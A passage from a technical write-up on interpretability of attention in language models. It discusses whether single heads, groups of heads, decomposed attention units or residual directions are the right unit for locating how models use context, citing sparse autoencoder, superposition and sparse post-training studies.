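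In Llama-3.1-8B, they seem to do so later. When Minder and colleagues patched the prompts to make the model follow the text, the text's answer stayed unlikely until after layer 24. Separate experiments using prompts with different answers also pointed to layer 24, whether the answer came from the text or from memory. This agrees with Kahardipraja and colleagues' finding that heads read the question in the middle layers and retrieve the answer later.

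Suppose 200 heads in the later layers each add 0.05 to the score for "Rome" when the component along u is 6, and nothing when it is −6. Changing the component from −6 to 6 raises the score by 10, although the effective number of heads supplying the answer is 200. The effect would be the same if a single head added all 10 points.

The patching experiment can't distinguish these cases either, because it misses heads that read the document the same way under both instructions. Some of these heads may also have passed information from the document to other tokens before layer 16, and changing the last token's vector doesn't remove that information.

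## Whether the single head is the right unit

Any count of heads depends on how the model's designer divided each layer. Training may give one head several operations or split one operation across several heads. In the second case, counting heads makes the operation look spread out, even though it is a single step in the computation.

### Two operations shared by two heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call this possibility attention superposition. They define an "attention unit" as a single operation that attends from certain tokens to certain others and moves one kind of information between them. Under this hypothesis, several heads can share a unit, and one head can take part in several.

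Suppose a document says that a museum in Paris opens at nine and is closed on Mondays. One operation copies the hour for questions about when the museum opens, and another copies the day for questions about when it is closed. Heads 3 and 7 each do part of both operations. The table shows how many points each head adds to the score of each possible answer.

| Question and answer | Head 3 | Head 7 | Together |
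|---|---|---|---|
| Hour: "nine" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hour: "Paris" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Day: "Monday" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Day: "Paris" | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Each head supplies half the score of each correct answer, so the effective number of heads is two for both questions. But an experimenter who removed one head at a time would conclude that head 7 copies hours and head 3 copies days. On the hour question, "nine" ties with "Paris" without head 7 but still wins without head 3. On the day question, removing head 3 causes a tie and removing head 7 does no harm. If she counted operations instead of heads, she would find one for each question.

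He et al. cite an earlier demonstration in which five known operations shared two heads. That demonstration used a constructed case, so it shows only that such sharing is possible.

### Heads with several jobs

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked for separate jobs within individual heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a vector as the sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from thousands that it learns in training. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "this text is about pets". Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on the combined outputs of all its heads. Each feature has a separate part for each head, so they could estimate which heads produce it.

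They then read the ten features most strongly linked to each of the model's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90 percent of the heads perform at least two tasks. One head in layer 10 copies digits from earlier in the text and also completes shortened web addresses. Disabling it reduced performance on both tasks more than disabling any other head in that layer did.

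The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job. The ten features of a head in layer 5 all track the topic of the text, but the topics are unrelated, so the researchers counted the head as having several jobs. They acknowledge that it could also count as a general context head.

The separate jobs of a head may correspond to separate directions in its queries and keys. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026), the researchers write a head's attention score as a sum:

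score = Σₖ σₖ (r · uₖ)(vₖ · s)

Here r is the vector at the position that reads, s is the vector at the position it reads from, and σₖ is the strength of each term. A term contributes most when r points along uₖ and s points along vₖ, so it can detect one particular pair of features. In a small artificial model, Franco and colleagues trained a head to attend when one chosen feature was present in the first token and another in the second. The strongest term lined up with those two features. When they used 20 pairs, all 20 lined up with terms.

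If real heads work this way, a few terms should account for most of the score on a given prompt. Franco and colleagues report evidence of this in GPT-2 and Pythia. Their method could separate the functions of one head, but it can't show that two heads share a function because it analyses each head on its own.

### How many operations are shared

To find shared operations, He and colleagues trained a replacement for each attention layer, made of many simple units. A unit has attention weights like a head's, but it reads only one number vⱼ from each token and writes along one fixed direction w:

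zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

output = zᵢ w

About 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M, and about 32,000 replace the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At each token, only the 64 units with the largest z contribute in Pythia, and only the top 128 in Llama. Training minimises the squared difference between the units' combined output and the original layer's output, while the original model stays fixed.

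He and colleagues judged whether a unit is spread across heads by dividing its output among the layer's original heads, in shares that sum to about one. They then counted the fewest heads that together supply more than 90 percent of the output. One unit predicts "you" after a word that "you" followed earlier, such as "thank". Two induction heads supply almost equal shares of its output, so its count is two.

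Their main text gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25 percent, but the detailed count for Pythia-160M gives about half. In that count, about half of the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. The 25 percent figure may cover only some of the spread units.

The 90 percent rule can also make a unit look more spread out than it is. If one head supplies 85 percent of a unit and three others supply 5 percent each, the count is three, but the effective number of heads is only 1.8.

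The method works on one layer at a time, so it misses operations that heads in different layers share. The Pythia texts were only 256 tokens long, too short to cover most of what the studies of books and long documents measure.

Kissane and colleagues found that some features in the second layer of a two-layer model come from several heads, while others come mostly from one. One feature is active in questions that begin with "Which" and makes a question mark more likely. Several heads each account for more than 10 percent of the variation in its activity, and together they draw mostly on the word "Which". For a feature that predicts "board" by induction, a single head accounts for 94 percent of the variation.

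Using smaller units doesn't always make context use look more concentrated, because retrieving one number from the prompt can still take several units. When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", three of the units that He and colleagues found bring information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Another three units identify 62 in the same way.

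### Several heads with different operations

Heads that contribute to the same answer may be doing different things. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that look redundant, but Kissane and colleagues found that one works mainly when at least two tokens before the target repeat, while the other needs only one repeated token. When they changed the earlier of two repeated tokens, the first head's average attention to the target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's was still 0.43.

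*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) describes a similar division in how Pythia-2.8B recalls facts. In a sentence such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to the Colosseum and raise the scores of facts about it, including "Italy". Others attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries. Both groups raise the score of "Italy". Some heads attend to both parts of the sentence, and their output is the sum of two separate contributions. Many heads in Oskin's census similarly mix several kinds of attention.

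The answer in this example comes from the model's weights, so the experiment doesn't measure retrieval from a document. But a document can also supply several clues to one answer. If ten heads each carry a different clue, the answer depends on ten operations, and merging the heads into one unit would hide that.

### Broad attention that summarises a text

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) shows that a head can carry useful information even when it spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens and seems to retrieve nothing in particular. The study covers six of the 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Their attention falls off slowly with distance and depends only weakly on which words are present.

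Gibson approximates the attention weight on position i as

aᵢ = posᵢ · content(xᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ posⱼ · content(xⱼ)

The factor posᵢ is the weight the head would give to that position if all the tokens were the same, and content(xᵢ) adjusts it for the actual token. In a broad head, the sum below the line averages over so many tokens that it hardly changes between texts with a similar mix of words. If it is treated as a constant, the combined effect of the six heads on a neuron in the feed-forward network becomes a simple sum:

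input to the neuron ≈ Σᵢ posᵢ · contribution(xᵢ)

Each word therefore pushes the neuron up or down by a fixed amount, weighted by its distance. Gibson calculated these amounts from the model's weights and one sample text. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "colour", "whilst" and "BBC" push it up, while "color", "gotten" and "Texas" push it down. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious writing or computer code.

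Across 1,000 web texts, the estimates had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contributions. They were less accurate for texts, such as the Bible, that have an unusual share of very common words.

Unlike finding a needle, this kind of reading doesn't depend much on any single word. If a 500-word passage contains 20 British spellings that contribute equally to the neuron, deleting one reduces their total contribution by only 5 percent. Wu's retrieval score would be close to zero for these heads, because they rarely put their largest attention weight on the token that the model is about to write.

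The six heads are half of the layer's heads, but they jointly produce one summary, and different neurons pick out different properties from it. Here a group of heads is a more natural unit than a single head. However, Gibson studied only the first layer and measured the effect on neurons, not on the model's predictions. It is also harder to analyse models this way if they encode position by rotating queries and keys, as Pythia does.

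### Training a model to use fewer connections

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took trained models and trained them further to use as few attention connections as possible. They added a gate to the connection between each pair of tokens in each head:

gateᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), otherwise 0

new weight = gateᵢⱼ × softmax weight

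The logistic function σ turns the match between query and key into a probability. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's average surprisal below a target. The penalty on connections becomes relatively stronger while the model predicts better than the target and weaker when it predicts worse.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
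| Average surprisal before | 3.48 nats | 2.25 nats |
| Target | 3.50 nats | 2.29 nats |
| Connections left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 nats of their targets. The reduction in connections is less drastic than it looks, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every connection in the original models counts as open, even those with negligible weights. Closing a gate also doesn't move its weight to other tokens, so a head with nothing to read can output nothing and no longer needs an attention sink.

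The small rise in surprisal may hide a loss of distant context. OLMo's target is 0.04 nats above its original surprisal. O'Connor and Andreas's models gained about that much from 512 extra tokens of context, so a model could lose a benefit of that size and still meet the target. GPT-2's texts are 64 tokens long, too short to contain any context that is distant by the definition in Oskin's census.

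Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of heads that could do a task. They ranked the heads by how much replacing each one's output changed the answer, kept the top ones, and fixed the outputs of the rest at zero or at their averages. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to keep 90 percent of its preference for the correct letter, while the sparse version needed 9. Across their other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

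The 61 heads may not be the smallest set that would work in the original model, because ranking heads one at a time can place redundant ones too low.

### Whether the simpler mechanism was there before

The nine heads could be the core of the original mechanism, with the redundant parts removed. Sparse training starts from the original weights, and in OLMo it changes them only in a restricted way. Draye and colleagues also found that it helped to train the sparse model to match the original's predictions. On the letter task, the selected heads show the induction pattern, which trained models already use for copying.

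But two models can make the same predictions through different mechanisms. Draye and colleagues trained two small models from scratch to add two-digit numbers, and both get the sums right. The ordinary model spreads information across all the tokens, while the one trained with a penalty on connections attends to the digits it has to add, and to the carried digit only when there is one. A model can reduce the penalty by dropping backup heads and moving their work elsewhere, and the researchers write that the model can "reorganise its connectivity".

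The hybrid models that Bick and colleagues retrained give another reason for caution, because the retraining may have moved lookup to other heads.

Testing the nine heads in the original GPT-2 would help settle the question. If the model kept most of its copying ability with only those heads, and lost it without them, sparse training would have revealed an existing mechanism. If the model copied just as well without them, the training would probably have created a new arrangement.

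The decompositions by He and colleagues and Kissane and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they leave the model unchanged. An autoencoder only describes a layer's output, and He's units have to reproduce that output at every layer. But both methods favour descriptions in which few parts are active at once, and He's units learn their own attention patterns. The units may therefore divide the computation in ways the model doesn't.

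### What would show that a mechanism has been located

Each candidate unit can explain some aspects of context use and leaves out others.

| Unit | What it can explain | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Operations that one head mostly carries out, such as predicting "board" by induction | Shared operations, and several jobs in one head |
| Group of heads | Backup heads, redundancy and joint summaries of a text | How many operations the group performs |
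| Decomposed unit | One operation shared by heads in the same layer | Operations that span layers, and output the units fail to reproduce |
| Direction in the residual stream | What information a token carries, or which source the model follows, as with the context-sensitivity direction | Which heads brought the information |

Three tests would show whether any of these units is a real part of the mechanism. The first is whether a description of the unit predicts what happens on new tasks. Kissane and colleagues applied this test to sentences in which GPT-2 small has to choose between "Mary" and "John". Earlier work had shown that the model uses some signal about the position of the repeated name. The features suggested that the signal is whether this name comes before or after the word "and".

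They checked this without the autoencoder by replacing the outputs of two attention layers with outputs from altered sentences. The model kept 93 percent of its preference for the right name when the altered sentences had different names and extra words but the same order around "and". It kept only 43 percent when the sole change was from "and" to "alongside", which matches the description's prediction that this change would matter more.

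The second test is to remove the unit and check whether later heads compensate. An experimenter would disable the unit twice, once with all later heads frozen at their original outputs and once with them free to respond. The difference between the two losses would show how much the later heads compensated. The experimenter would then need to check whether those heads fetched the same information or, like the negative heads in GPT-2 small, only stopped suppressing the answer. The path patching that He and colleagues used corresponds to the first run alone, so it can't detect compensation.

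Removal can also show whether a decomposed unit is better than a head. In the two-head example, subtracting the hour operation from both heads would remove the points for "nine" without affecting the day question. Removing either whole head takes points from both "nine" and "Monday".

The third test is whether the unit alone can restore the answer. The experimenter would blank out the hour in the document, replace the output of every other context-reading part with its average, and insert the unit's output from the intact run. The circuit tests by Draye and colleagues come close, since they keep the selected heads and freeze the others. But a unit late in a relay can pass this test even when the heads that supply it are left out, as in the museum example. To locate the whole mechanism, the experimenter would have to let the selected units read the intact document themselves, with everything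 else still replaced.

A test of broad reading should measure restoration of the context gain over a long passage rather than of a single answer. In GPT-2 small, an experimenter could replace the output of the six broad heads with the weighted sum of words that Gibson calculated and measure how much of the gain from earlier text remains.
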